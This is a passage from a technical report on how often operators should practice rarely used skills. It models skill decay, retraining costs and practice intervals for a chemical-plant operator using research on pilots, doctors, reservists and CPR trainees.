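A generator either starts or fails to start, whereas skill fades gradually. This difference doesn't affect the average cost if expected harm is proportional to the skill lost, as the basic practice model assumes. It would matter a great deal if forgetting were harmless up to some point. Suppose the plant operator could handle any failure for eight months after practice and none after that. Practicing just before each eight-month period ended would cost the plant about $3,000 a year and prevent all the loss from lapsed skill, whereas the smooth forgetting curve gives a minimum cost of $13,800. Operators would reach that point at different times, so a sensible schedule would need a margin.

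Some models of equipment failure include a stage between working and broken. Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade (2019), in *Imperfect Inspection of a System With Unrevealed Failure*, describe a pipeline valve that can be good, defective or failed. A defective valve leaks somewhat but still does its job. Aven (2009), in *Optimal test Interval for a Monotone Safety System*, treats a similar delay between fault and failure in systems with several components. An operator whose skill has partly faded resembles the defective valve, and a good test might catch the decline before it leads to a failure.

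But early decline is easy to miss. Cavalcante and colleagues assume that tests can give wrong results, and find that inspection is worth its cost only if these errors are not too common. Replacing the valve on a fixed schedule, whatever the tests show, helps compensate for poor inspections. For operators, the equivalent would be regular practice, even for those who keep passing their tests.

A test never quite reproduces an emergency. Cavalcante and colleagues compare the problem to fire drills and cite Fukushima, where the backup power systems would have passed regular tests before the flood disabled them. Simulator sessions have the same weakness.

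Unlike a simple equipment test, practice also restores the skill, whether or not it had lapsed. Nakagawa compared tests that make a generator as good as new with tests that only show whether it works. In his example, the generator becomes more likely to fail as it ages and has an average life of 2,000 hours.

| Loss if the generator is dead in a power cut | Best interval if a test renews it | Best interval if a test only shows its state |
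|---|---|---|
| $150 | 439 hours | 594 hours |
| $250 | 369 hours | 399 hours |
| $350 | 330 hours | 318 hours |

When little is at stake, a test that only shows the generator's state should be less frequent than one that also renews it, since it achieves less for the same money. When the potential loss is larger, the test that only shows the state should be slightly more frequent, probably because a generator that passes it keeps aging. If the failure rate were constant, both kinds of test should be equally frequent. Practice is closer to a test that renews the generator, while a skill examination is closer to one that only shows its state.

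The analogy between testing equipment and practicing a task is weakest when it comes to repetition. Engineers commonly assume that each test start adds wear to emergency diesels and feedwater pumps. Even without this wear, a device needs more frequent testing as it ages. In one example in *Inspection Policies*, the first test comes after 206 hours and the second 102 hours later, and by the fourteenth test the interval has fallen to 47 hours. People, however, learn from repetition, so an operator who has practiced many times may forget more slowly and need less frequent practice.

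## How fast skills decay without practice

The plant's decay rate of 0.5 per year is invented. To replace it with a measured rate, the owner needs a retention curve, which plots how much skill people still have against the time since their last practice. Researchers have tested retention on many kinds of tasks, but mostly after days or weeks, and their results differ on the shape of the curve over months and years.

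### Exponential and power-law forgetting

Under exponential loss, people lose the same fraction of their remaining skill every year. Under power-law loss, that fraction shrinks with time, so skill falls quickly at first and then levels off. For example, if s = (1 + 12t)^(−0.2), with t in years, skill falls to 60 percent of its starting level after one year, as it does on an exponential curve with δ = 0.51.

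| Time since practice | Exponential curve | Power curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 96% | 87% |
| 3 months | 88% | 76% |
| 6 months | 77% | 68% |
| 1 year | 60% | 60% |
| 2 years | 36% | 53% |
| 5 years | 8% | 44% |

A single test at the one-year mark could not tell them apart.

The operator should still practice once the rate of expected loss reaches the schedule's average yearly cost. For any retention curve, that happens when

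∫₀ᵀ s(t) dt − T × s(T) = c/(λH)

The integral is the area under the retention curve between one session and the next. For the plant, c/(λH) is 0.02 years, which gives an interval of 107 days with the exponential curve and 84 days with the power curve. A straight line through the same 60 percent retention point gives 115 days.

The choice of curve has a larger effect on the plant's yearly cost than on its practice schedule. The best schedule costs $13,900 a year under exponential loss and $23,300 under power-law loss, because operators on the power-law curve lose so much skill in the first few weeks. But if the plant assumed exponential loss and its operators actually followed the power-law curve, practicing every 107 days would cost only about $300 a year more than the best schedule.

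When failures are rarer, the power curve can give a longer practice interval than the exponential curve, instead of a shorter one. At one failure in 100 years, the interval is 1.05 years with the exponential curve and 1.87 years with the power curve, because by then the power curve has flattened and waiting longer loses little more skill. At one failure in 1,000 years, the exponential curve implies never practicing. The power curve gives an interval of 26 years, which for most operators also means never practicing.

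Some test results do level off. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a study of 205 medical students trained in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Retention was 90 percent after one month, 74 percent after 18 months, 62 percent after 30 and 61 percent after 42. No single exponential curve fits these figures, because δ would have to be about 1.3 to match the first and 0.14 to match the last. The study compared different students instead of following the same ones, so differences between the groups could account for part of the pattern. Gawron describes a 1973 study of 15 naval aviators who landed on a simulated aircraft carrier. Those who hadn't flown for a year did slightly worse than current pilots, but those who hadn't flown for two years did no worse than the one-year group.

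*Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* found that emergency physicians who had trained on simulated pediatric procedures performed best in the first six months and less well afterwards.

Averaging can also create a curve that nobody follows. Suppose two operators both forget exponentially, one with a δ of 0.1 and the other with a δ of 1.2. Their average is 60 percent after one year and 30 percent after five, whereas a single exponential curve that fell to 60 percent after one year would fall to 8 percent after five. A researcher who saw only the average might well mistake it for a power law. On the plant's figures, the slow forgetter should practice every 236 days and the fast one every 72, but a researcher could not learn this from any curve fitted to the average.

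### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines many studies by putting their results on a common scale. For skill loss, the usual unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores differ. Someone at the 50th percentile of a freshly trained group who loses one standard deviation drops to about the 16th.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) is the best-known meta-analysis. It used 189 data points from 53 articles. According to *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), which gives two figures for the longest gaps, the 1998 study found almost no loss within a day of training and a loss of about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. Only three data points covered gaps of more than a year, and about half covered a week or less.

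The loss also didn't grow steadily with time. It was about 1.0 standard deviation after one to seven days but only 0.65 after one to three months, probably because studies with different gaps tested different tasks. Some tasks were artificial, such as memorizing nonsense syllables, which people may forget within days. When Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same period that tested only movement skills, accuracy fell by just 0.13 standard deviations in the first week.

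*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of Tatel's analysis, combines 1,344 results from 457 reports, again on skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations per month without regular use. Speed fell by 0.06, as did scores that mixed speed with accuracy. Tatel also compared these losses with what people had gained in training:

| Time since training | Accuracy gain left | Speed gain left | Mixed-score gain left |
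|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 months | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 1 year | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 2 years | None | 12% | 16% |

Half the gain was gone after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores. If the loss is exponential, the decay rate δ is 0.69 divided by the half-life in years, or 1.28 for accuracy, 0.64 for speed and 0.76 for mixed scores. All three are higher than the plant's 0.5. Using them would shorten the plant's practice interval from 108 days to 70 days if a takeover depends on accuracy, or to 96 days if it depends on speed.

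These rates are rough. Of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main data, 44 percent were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. The length of the gap explained just 14 percent of the variation in the accuracy results.

Tatel's results also do little to settle the shape of the decline. It looked linear, and curves fitted the speed and mixed scores no better than a straight line did. A curve did fit the accuracy scores better, but Tatel rejected it as implausible because it implied that skill would eventually rise again without practice. The straight line for accuracy starts a quarter of a standard deviation below full skill at a gap of zero, which may reflect a fast early drop that a straight line can't capture.

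Converting a drop in standard deviations into retained skill depends on how far above the minimum the person started, because s is a probability of handling a takeover, not a test score. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a group's average is one standard deviation above the passing level, so 84 percent pass. After about ten months, accuracy has fallen by one standard deviation and 50 percent pass, so s is 0.59 and δ is about 0.6. If the group's average starts two standard deviations above the passing level, the same drop lowers the pass rate only from 98 percent to 84, and δ is about 0.2.

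People can miss a strict pass mark and still have some of the skills being tested. *Retention of first aid and basic life support skills* found that almost all the medical students failed the exam a year after their course, although they could still check vital signs and start CPR when appropriate. Their performance did not decline further after that.

### Why some skills last longer

Overlearning means continuing to practice a task after one can already do it. In a 1971 experiment described by Gawron, 80 students learned to balance on an unstable platform. Four weeks later, those who had done 200 percent extra practice retained the skill better than those who had done no extra practice. After gaps of one to four months, crew members in simulated space missions who had trained for 60 trials lost twice as much skill as those who had trained for 120.

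The advantage of extra training may not last. In a 1958 tracking experiment with 465 students, those who had trained for eight hours were no better after two years than those who had trained for one hour. Prophet concluded in a 1976 review, also in Gawron's survey, that the amount people forget depends mostly on the length of the gap and very little on their initial skill. Extra training would then help because people who start with more skill have more left after the same loss. A 20-point drop is 22 percent of a score of 90, but 33 percent of a score of 60.

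Starting above the pass mark would also delay the fall in pass rates. If the group that starts two standard deviations above the mark loses a second standard deviation, its pass rate drops from 84 percent to 50, a much bigger fall than after the first. The pass rate would stay high for a while and then fall quickly, which is roughly the pattern among the emergency physicians.

The kind of task matters too, though researchers disagree about how. In a 1972 study of simulated spaceflight, people's continuous control of the vehicle held up fairly well for three months without practice, but their performance of fixed procedures was much worse after only one month. This suggests that the plant operator might still steer a temperature back to its target after forgetting the order of the valves in a start-up. Prophet, however, found no fundamental difference between control tasks and procedures after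 allowing for how well organized the task is. Steps that follow from one another are easier to remember than an arbitrary list.

*Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that medical skills decline at different rates. Emergency airway and defibrillation skills declined four to six months after training, and keyhole surgery skills after six to eight months. Skill at inserting dialysis catheters did not decline until after a year. These are the times when researchers detected a decline, so they depend partly on when the tests were held.

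The effect of complexity is less clear. *Surgery and technical skill decay* reports that medical students lost moderately difficult and difficult keyhole surgery skills within 11 weeks, the shortest time to skill loss it found. In another study it covers, only certain skills, presumably the most complex, had faded by six months. Tatel, however, found that across many fields people tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones. But the simple tasks were often artificial laboratory exercises, which people forget faster than real work, so Tatel could not separate the effect of complexity from that of artificiality.

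There is less evidence on feedback. In one experiment in Gawron's review, 142 students trained with a warning tone that sounded either after small errors or only after large ones. The choice of tone setting did not affect how well they performed later. This result does not cover training without feedback, which could leave people practicing mistakes.

People also differ in how fast their skills decay. In 1970, Carron and Marteniuk tested 150 high school students on a balancing task and retested them 14 days later. The better balancers had improved and the weaker ones had got worse, so a common practice interval would have suited neither group.

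### People who kept working

Researchers can prevent people from practicing during a laboratory study, but employers usually can't do this at work, so workplace studies tend to measure milder decay than that in the plant model.

*Examining Operational Skill Decay* (Holt, Schreiber and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes pure decay, the loss over a period with no practice, from residual decay, the loss that remains after ordinary work and training. The study examined residual decay in F-16 pilots, who trained for a week in networked simulators and returned after three or six months. Of the 27 four-pilot teams that signed up, 18 (72 pilots) provided complete data. No measure of mission outcome, such as how many enemy aircraft the team stopped, showed a significant loss.

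The teams that returned after three months had got worse on five measures of how well they kept enemies at a safe distance, while the teams that returned after six months had improved on the same measures. For example, the time that enemies spent dangerously close was 42 percent worse in the three-month group and 52 percent better in the six-month group. The extra three months away are unlikely to have made the pilots better. Holt and colleagues suggest that the six-month teams may have been tested during a busy period of training, but couldn't check because no pilot fully completed the activity log.

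The study would probably have missed a moderate decline. The sample was small, the pilots averaged 930 hours in the F-16, and almost every mission was succeeding by the end of the first week, which left little room for the scores to reflect differences in skill. Some teams may also have prepared for the return visit. The results do suggest that experienced pilots who keep flying lose little skill in six months, but an operator who only watches a screen does not have regular practice to protect their skills.

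Helicopter crews who train to escape from a sinking aircraft are more like the plant operator, since they almost never do it for real. There is very little evidence on how often they should retrain. In *Self-Assessed Preferred Retraining Intervals of Helicopter Underwater Egress Training (HUET)*, Bottenheft, Oprins and colleagues (2019) could cite only one earlier retention study, which covered 52 people in the offshore industry and supported a first refresher after six months. The researchers asked 132 Dutch air force crew members to rate their own competence and say how often they wanted to retrain.

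The 36 maritime crew, who retrained every year, rated their knowledge and confidence lower the longer it had been since their last course. The other 96 people retrained every three years, and their ratings did not vary significantly with time since the last course. Both groups wanted the gaps between courses to lengthen as they completed more courses. The maritime crew preferred gaps of up to 22 months and the others up to 33, so their preferences may partly reflect the schedules they were used to.

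The study did not require anyone to perform an actual escape, and people's ratings of themselves may not be a reliable substitute. Gawron describes a 1973 study in which private and commercial pilots' assessments of their own skill had no effect on how well they did in test flights.

### Pilots and doctors who work with automation

Airline pilots are a better comparison for the plant in one respect, because automation does much of their work. In simulator tests by Casner and colleagues (2014), cited by Gan and Gan, pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. For the plant, this would mean spending more of each session diagnosing faults and less moving the controls. Bainbridge worried more about losing fine manual control. The two kinds of skill may fade differently in different jobs, and most pilots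 still do some manual flying.

Recent practice seems to matter more than a long career. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand and found that recent flight practice predicted performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school.

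Both studies were observational, so part of the link between practice and skill may exist because pilots who are good at flying by hand choose to do it more often. Neither result gives a value for δ. Estimating δ would require comparing pilots at known times after they stopped practicing.

Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which unaided detection of precancerous growths fell from 28.4 percent of procedures to 22.4 percent. If lost skill accounted for the whole fall, s would be 0.79.

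Other explanations are possible. Doctors who had become used to AI might search less carefully without it, even if they could still recognize every growth. Or the clinics might have used AI for the patients most likely to have growths, which would leave fewer to find in the remaining procedures.

Even if skill did decline, 0.79 can't be converted into a decay rate for the plant, because δ describes what happens when practice stops altogether, and the doctors never stopped performing colonoscopies. They lost some of their unaided practice and may have picked up new habits from working with the AI.

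A fairer test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then show both groups the same recorded procedures so that differences between patients could not affect the results. Taking the AI away for a while might also help distinguish lost skill from reduced care. Doctors who had only become less careful could recover as soon as someone told them to concentrate, while a lost skill should take some practice to return.

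### Why tests disturb the measurement

Frank and Kluge's wastewater experiment showed that each test of a skill is also practice, so testing the same people repeatedly makes the retention curve look flatter than it should.

Suppose the plant tests an operator every three months for a year, and each test restores half of the skill lost since full practice. If the true δ is 0.5, the operator would score 80 percent on the fourth test, compared with 61 percent without the earlier tests. An owner who overlooked the skill restored by those tests would estimate δ at 0.23 and schedule practice every 159 days instead of every 108.

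Taking a test can slow the loss of a skill. In 1969, Grimsley tested army trainees on a missile control panel. Some took their first test after six weeks, and others took one after four weeks and another at six. At six weeks, the trainees who had already taken a test got more right. Tatel found a similar effect across many studies. When people could occasionally perform the task, including in earlier tests, their accuracy fell 0.06 standard deviations less per month.

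People can relearn a skill during the test. Tatel describes a golfer who misses the first putt badly, then putts the next nine close to the hole. The average of the ten putts looks fine, but an operator facing a real failure may get only the first attempt. In 378 of the 1,352 comparisons in Tatel's data, people performed better after the gap than before it, and 122 of those gaps were longer than a week. Some of these people may have traded speed for accuracy or the reverse, since working more slowly can raise an accuracy score even as skill declines.

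Skill decay can be measured by dividing trainees at random into groups, testing each group once after a different interval, and counting only the first attempt. This takes many more people than retesting one group, and a single attempt is a noisy measure. A plant with a dozen operators has too few people to do this and would have to use figures from elsewhere.

Few studies were designed to measure how fast skills decay. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found that 81 percent of the studies it reviewed measured retention to judge a teaching method, and that most articles didn't explain why they tested people when they did. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that there is still no definitive answer to how much skill people keep after a period without practice, and shows that different ways of measuring and analyzing the same performance can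 bias the estimate.

### A decay rate for one task

In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, people who had learned microsurgical stitching on a tube took a median of six minutes longer a year later and made 13 more errors, mostly dropping the needle or thread. They kept more than half of what they had gained in training. The table converts these results into decay rates, assuming exponential loss. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, the values reasonably consistent with the data.

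| Measure | Training gain left after one year | Decay rate δ |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 76% (60–86%) | 0.27 (0.15–0.51) |
| Avoiding errors | 68% (25–92%) | 0.39 (0.08–1.39) |
| Quality rating | 60% (25–75%) | 0.51 (0.29–1.39) |

The best estimates of δ therefore run from 0.27 to 0.51, but the data are consistent with anything from 0.08 to 1.39. These people were novices, and experienced surgeons would probably forget more slowly. A single test after a year also can't show whether most of the loss came in the first month.

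If the plant operator's skill faded at these rates, the best interval between practices would be 107 to 144 days under the best estimates and 67 to 258 days across the full range. Practicing every 108 days would cost about $2,200 a year more than the best schedule if the true δ were at either extreme.

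## Relearning time, and whether to retrain only when needed

A year after training, the microsurgery students did the stitching task once, rested for about five minutes and did it again. On the second attempt they were as fast as they had been just after training. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports that their other losses shrank but did not disappear. They still made a median of five more errors than after training, and their quality rating was a point lower on a scale from 4 to 12. The repeat took about half an hour, compared with eight hours for the original course.

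Some of the speed may never have been lost. The students had warmed up with six stitches before the earlier tests but not before the first test a year later.

If skills come back this quickly, an owner might skip scheduled practice and retrain people only when a failure occurs. That can work if people can relearn the task in the time available after the failure.

### How much faster a skill comes back

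Psychologists use the term "savings" for the share of the original learning effort that a person avoids when relearning. Someone who needed 25 repetitions to learn a list and 20 to relearn it has savings of 20 percent. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the measure in 1885. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated his best-known experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*. Dros, the only subject, spent 70 hours learning and relearning nonsense syllables. After 20 minutes, relearning took 16.3 repetitions instead of the original 30.8, a saving of 47 percent. After 31 days, it took 28.2 instead of 29.4, a saving of 4 percent.

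Practical skills are easier to relearn than nonsense syllables. A 1972 review cited by Gawron found that people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half the original number of trials. In a 1971 study, commercial pilots' performance kept declining until about five and a half years after they qualified, but they needed only 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air to become proficient again. Private pilots needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in the air.

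Relearning seems to take longer after a longer gap. A 1957 experiment with gaps of up to a year found this, and crew members in simulated space missions relearned their tasks faster after 30 days than after 200. But Bodilly and colleagues found few studies that tried to measure relearning time, and none that linked it to the kind of task.

The amount of original training might also affect relearning time. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, prove mathematically that savings do not depend on how well a person first learned the material. Relearning after a given gap would then take a fixed share of the original training time. A 1960 study of instrument flying fits this prediction. After 120 days, the group with more training needed more trials to regain its own earlier level, but not more in proportion to its original training. A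 1958 experiment does not fit, because people with more training needed fewer trials in proportion to their original training.

After a long enough gap, the benefit of training may be gone. *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* found that the benefit of a course had disappeared after four years. It recommends retraining every two years, or otherwise retaking the course within four years.

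### When longer gaps make sessions cost more

The basic model assumes that a $2,000 session restores full skill no matter how long the gap since the last one. More realistically, a session's cost has a fixed part, a, for things like covering the operator's shift, and a part that grows with the fraction of skill lost, 1 − s.

Suppose first that the second part is proportional to the loss, so that a session costs a + k(1 − s), where k is the extra cost of relearning the whole skill. Let a be $2,000 and k be $20,000. An operator kept close to full skill loses it at a rate of nearly 50 percent a year, so the plant has to pay for relearning nearly half the skill each year. That costs a little under $10,000 whether the operator relearns it in two long sessions or ten short ones, so it hardly affects the choice of interval. The exact condition becomes

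1 − e^(−x)(1 + x) = aδ/(λH − kδ)

where x is again δT. The best interval is 115 days instead of 108, even though each session now costs about $4,900. A planner who put $4,900 into the original formula would choose 175 days, and the plant would pay about $1,100 a year more than it had to.

Now suppose that the second part is b times the square of the loss. Relearning 20 percent of the skill then costs four times as much as relearning 10 percent, so two short sessions are cheaper than one long one. When the interval is short, the loss is about δT, and relearning adds about bδ²T to the yearly cost. The expected harm from lapsed skill is about λHδT/2. Setting the sum of the two equal to the fixed cost, a/T, gives

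T ≈ √(2a/(λHδ + 2bδ²))

With b at $20,000, this comes to 94 days, compared with 103 under the ordinary square-root rule. With b at $100,000, it comes to 73 days. The exact intervals are slightly longer:

| Extra cost of relearning the whole skill | Best interval if cost is proportional to the loss | Best interval if cost rises with the square of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 108 days | 108 days |
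| $20,000 | 115 days | 100 days |
| $100,000 | 157 days | 78 days |

The proportional cost matters more at $100,000 because forgetting slows as skill declines. The cost of relearning then almost stops growing, which makes waiting more attractive. If a + k reaches λH/δ, which is $200,000 for the plant, the cheapest policy is never to practice.

Relearning time may grow even less than proportionally with the skill lost, because the first practice after a gap often brings the largest gain, as it did for the microsurgery students' speed. If each hour of practice removes half of the remaining loss, an operator who has lost twice as much skill needs only one more hour. That would favor somewhat longer intervals between practice sessions. It is more plausible that relearning time grows with the square of the loss where a long gap turns a short refresher into a full course, as it might for the emergency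 physicians.

### Restoring skill between two limits

*(P, p) retraining policies* (Katsikopoulos, 2007) bases retraining on the probability that a person still has the skill, rather than on the calendar. The goal is to keep that probability between two limits at the lowest cost. Under the (P, p) policy, the person waits until the probability has fallen almost to the lower limit, then trains until it is just below the upper one. Some shops restock the same way, refilling a shelf only when it is nearly empty.

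Katsikopoulos shows that, with very few assumptions about costs, retraining only when needed is guaranteed to be the cheapest policy if the relearning and forgetting curves meet two conditions. Power functions meet these conditions. Exponential functions don't, so the policy could still be the cheapest in a particular exponential case, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

An exponential example shows how it can fail. Suppose δ is 0.5, each hour of practice halves the shortfall, and the limits are 70 and 95 percent. Going from 70 to 95 percent takes 2.6 hours, and the operator falls back to 70 percent after 7.3 months, so this schedule requires 4.2 hours of practice a year. Stopping at 80 percent takes 35 minutes and lasts 3.2 months, or 2.2 hours a year. The shorter sessions need about half as much practice to keep the operator within the limits, because they skip the slow gains near the top.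 But if every session also needs an hour of setup, the two schedules take about the same total time.

Researchers disagree about which curve describes learning. Ritter, Baxter and colleagues (2010) explain in *Learning and Retention* that learning times usually look like a power law, but perhaps only because of averaging, as with forgetting, and that data from individuals may fit an exponential curve better. They say the two curves have much the same implications for users of equipment. The choice of curve matters more for the (P, p) policy, because a plant schedules retraining for particular operators.

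If forgetting is perfectly predictable, the policy is the same as retraining at a fixed interval, which is 7.3 months in the example. The two differ when operators forget at different rates or get unplanned practice, and the plant then has to keep measuring their skill.

Dar-Ei's cost models concern regular refresher courses that bring people back to peak performance, to make wrong responses to danger less likely. Reaching that peak can take a long time. The operator who needs 2.6 hours to get from 70 to 95 percent needs another 2.3 hours to reach 99. At the chemical plant, going from 95 to 99 percent would prevent about $1,100 of expected harm over a 108-day interval, so the extra 2.3 hours are worthwhile only if they cost less than that.

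### Leaving retraining until the call-up

Military reservists are the best-studied case of retraining on demand. Bodilly and colleagues suggested comparing the time a skill takes to refresh with the time available once the armed forces mobilize. They gave three example rules:

- Do not refresh a skill that takes almost no time to refresh, or that stays above the required minimum for more than six years.
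- Refresh a skill periodically if this takes less than two weeks.
- Retrain at mobilization if refreshing takes more than two weeks but less than the time available then.

Two weeks a year was an optimistic guess at how long reservists would volunteer to train. Yearly training is too short to restore the skills that take longest to relearn, so the rules leave those skills until a crisis. If mobilization doesn't allow enough time either, the services have to find other people.

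Bodilly and colleagues also applied this reasoning to different kinds of task. A year after training, more than half of Army trainees could correctly perform tasks with fewer than nine steps, but fewer than 10 percent could do so for tasks with 15 steps. Reservists might therefore need to refresh tasks with ten or more steps at least every six months. Tracking an aircraft takes a long time to learn but fades slowly, so an intensive course at mobilization might be enough.

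The retraining lag, the time between deciding to retrain someone and having a usable skill, includes more than the course itself. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) describes a 1993 mobilization exercise in which five days of training came between four days of reception and five days of final processing. The Army planned to give recalled reservists about two weeks, about four weeks or up to several months of training, depending only on how long they had been away. With the same nine days of reception and final processing, the four-week course would take 37 days. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, had noted that many of these reservists would deploy within 30 days of mobilization.

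The Army recalled some reservists in January 1991, during the Gulf War. Evans (1992), in *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM*, followed 241 infantrymen through refresher training. Most performed well and showed little loss of basic skills. But the Army had recalled only people who had entered the reserve pool within the previous 12 months, so their success is weak evidence about longer gaps.

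Volunteers in the 1993 exercise had left active duty anywhere from seven months to more than ten years earlier. Wisher and colleagues analyzed results from 76 combat engineers. On questions about the engineering tasks covered in training, the engineers' average score rose from 62.2 to 74.1 percent. On questions about untrained tasks, it stayed at about 48 percent, which suggests that the training caused the improvement. But scores on general soldiering tasks, which the training also covered, stayed at about 57 percent.

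Time away had no consistent effect on how much the engineers knew at the start or how much they gained. Aptitude made more difference: after training, 93 percent of those in the upper half on an aptitude test reached the 70 percent pass mark, compared with 47 percent of those in the lower half. These results count against assigning courses by time away alone, and they raise some doubt about whether relearning always gets harder as the gap grows. However, everyone had the same five days, so the exercise measured how much people relearned, not how long each would have needed. The volunteers who had been away longest may also have been unusually motivated.

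After five days, a quarter of the engineers who had served a full tour were still below the pass mark, as were nearly half of those whose only active duty had been their initial training.

Retraining on demand may also save money. Gawron describes a 1973 survey of Army aviators whose results suggested that excusing pilots from flying and giving them a refresher later would produce better-qualified pilots at lower cost than the traditional flying program. The survey did not test the two programs against each other.

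### Training that arrives too late

Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organization must already have when a failure begins, if new training takes time to help. In their example, an automated error-checker stops working and people have to find the errors themselves. These people need a capability of at least K at every decision. They keep a fraction q of their capability each period, and training that begins when the checker fails starts to help L periods later.

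Existing skill must therefore cover the current decision and the next L − 1 decisions. If no other training takes effect in the meantime, the starting capability must be at least

K/q^(L − 1)

Suppose the required level of capability is 1, people lose 10 percent of their capability each period, and new training takes four periods to help. A team that starts at 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. To still be at 1 for the fourth decision, it must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. With a 12-period lag, it would have to start at about 3.2.

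Training already under way reduces the reserve the team needs. If an earlier course adds 0.25 in time for the third decision, a starting level of 1.11 is enough. The team also needs less if checking by hand keeps it in practice, if qualified help arrives early, or if the checker is working again before the new training would have taken effect.

Gan and Gan suggest estimating the lag from how long trainees take to become competent. This is a cautious estimate, because new staff may begin to help before they are fully competent.

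The chemical-plant operator's skill cannot exceed full skill, where s is 1 just after practice, so the plant cannot build up a reserve and has to book sessions early. Suppose the plant wants s to stay above 0.8, and a session takes two months to arrange. With δ at 0.5, retained skill falls to 0.8 about 163 days after practice, so the plant must book the next session by day 102, when s is still 0.87. If it waited to book until s reached 0.8, the operator would be below that limit for two months.

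### When retraining on demand is enough

Retraining on demand doesn't help an operator who has only minutes to respond. But suppose every failure at the plant developed slowly enough to allow two days of retraining first. If relearning the whole skill costs $22,000, as in the proportional example with k at $20,000, the plant would spend an average of $2,200 a year on retraining. With the same session costs but no warning of failures, the best schedule of regular practice costs about $23,100 a year, including the remaining harm.

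On these figures, retraining only when needed is cheapest as long as no more than about one failure in 11 comes without enough warning. If one in four did, retraining only when needed would cost about $26,700 a year. Adding practice every nine or ten months would reduce the total to about $15,600.

These figures hold only if an instructor and a simulator are free when the warning comes. If a software fault affected a hundred plants at once, most would have to wait, and the retraining lag could grow from days to months.

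A plant can also gain time by stopping production. If it could always shut down safely while the operator spent two days relearning, retraining only when needed would be cheapest as long as lost production cost less than about $45,000 a day. Gan and Gan point out that the required human reserve can be small or zero if an organization can safely delay a decision, suspend the service or bring in outside experts in time.

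An organization that cannot stop work completely may be able to hold back more of it. In Gan and Gan's example, people working without the checker need only about half as much capability to catch 90 percent of errors if they are allowed to wrongly flag 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent.

But stopping may itself take skill. The Superior refinery exploded while an inexperienced crew was shutting a unit down. A plant that plans to stop and retrain still needs either a reliable automatic shutdown or operators who regularly practice shutting down by hand.

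## How the spacing of sessions changes later forgetting

So far, this report has treated δ as fixed for a given task and person, but practice can change it. People forget more slowly when they spread the same practice over time instead of massing it together, which is known as the spacing effect. Jastrzembski, Gluck and Gunzelmann (2006), in *Knowledge Tracing and Prediction of Future Trainee Performance*, connect this effect with Jost's law, which states that if two memories are equally strong now, the older one will fade more slowly. An operator who has had several well-spaced sessions may therefore need practice less often than a newly trained one, in which case no single interval would suit both.

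### Three sessions with a falling decay rate

As an invented example, suppose the plant operator's δ is 0.5 after the first session, 0.4 after the second, and 0.3 after the third and every later session. Recomputing the interval with the square-root rule after each session gives 103, 115 and 133 days.

Most of the benefit comes from slower forgetting, not from longer intervals. In the square-root approximation, practicing every 103 days costs about $14,100 a year when δ is 0.5 and $11,300 when it is 0.3. Lengthening the interval to 133 days saves only about $360 more a year.

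Recomputing the rule this way treats each new forgetting rate δ as permanent. A planner who expects δ to fall should hold the early sessions sooner than this rule suggests, because each session slows later forgetting. The operator should practice when the expected loss reaches a rate of about $11,000 a year, which is the yearly cost the plant will eventually settle at. With the plant's figures, this happens whenever the operator has lost 11 percent of the skill.

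| After session | Decay rate δ | Interval if the rule is recomputed | Interval if the plant plans ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 103 days | 80 days |
| Second | 0.4 | 115 days | 100 days |
| Third | 0.3 | 133 days | 133 days |

Planning ahead saves less than $150 in total, but it leads to a simple rule of practicing whenever skill falls to a certain level, however long that takes.

The calculation assumes that a session slows forgetting by the same amount no matter when it happens. The spacing effect implies otherwise, so the early sessions should not be too close together. When two study sessions are followed by a test, lengthening the gap between the sessions usually raises the test score at first and then lowers it, and the best gap is longer when the test is later (Lindsey, 2014, *Probabilistic Models of Student Learning and Forgetting*). In some earlier studies, people with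 longer gaps also got more relearning trials, so Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) held the number of trials constant.

Experiments comparing widening gaps with equal ones have had mixed results. Eglington and Pavlik (2020) cite three in *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*. In one, widening gaps led to better memory at a final test. In another, equal gaps could do better if learners received feedback. In the third, the two schedules did equally well at the final test, but people remembered more on average during practice when the gaps widened. The third result is encouraging for the plant, where a failure can come at any time and the operator's average readiness matters more than a score on one final date.

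*Nursing training and retraining on cardiopulmonary resuscitation* offers some evidence of slower forgetting in the workplace. In the study, 56 nursing staff took a CPR course and retrained nine months later. Their practical skills fell by 7.6 percent after the first course and 5.3 percent after the second. If both declines took nine months, δ fell from about 0.11 to 0.07, which would lengthen the best interval by about 20 percent. The staff had had more practice by the second course, so the spacing may not have caused the slower decline.

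### Predicting when one person will fall below a standard

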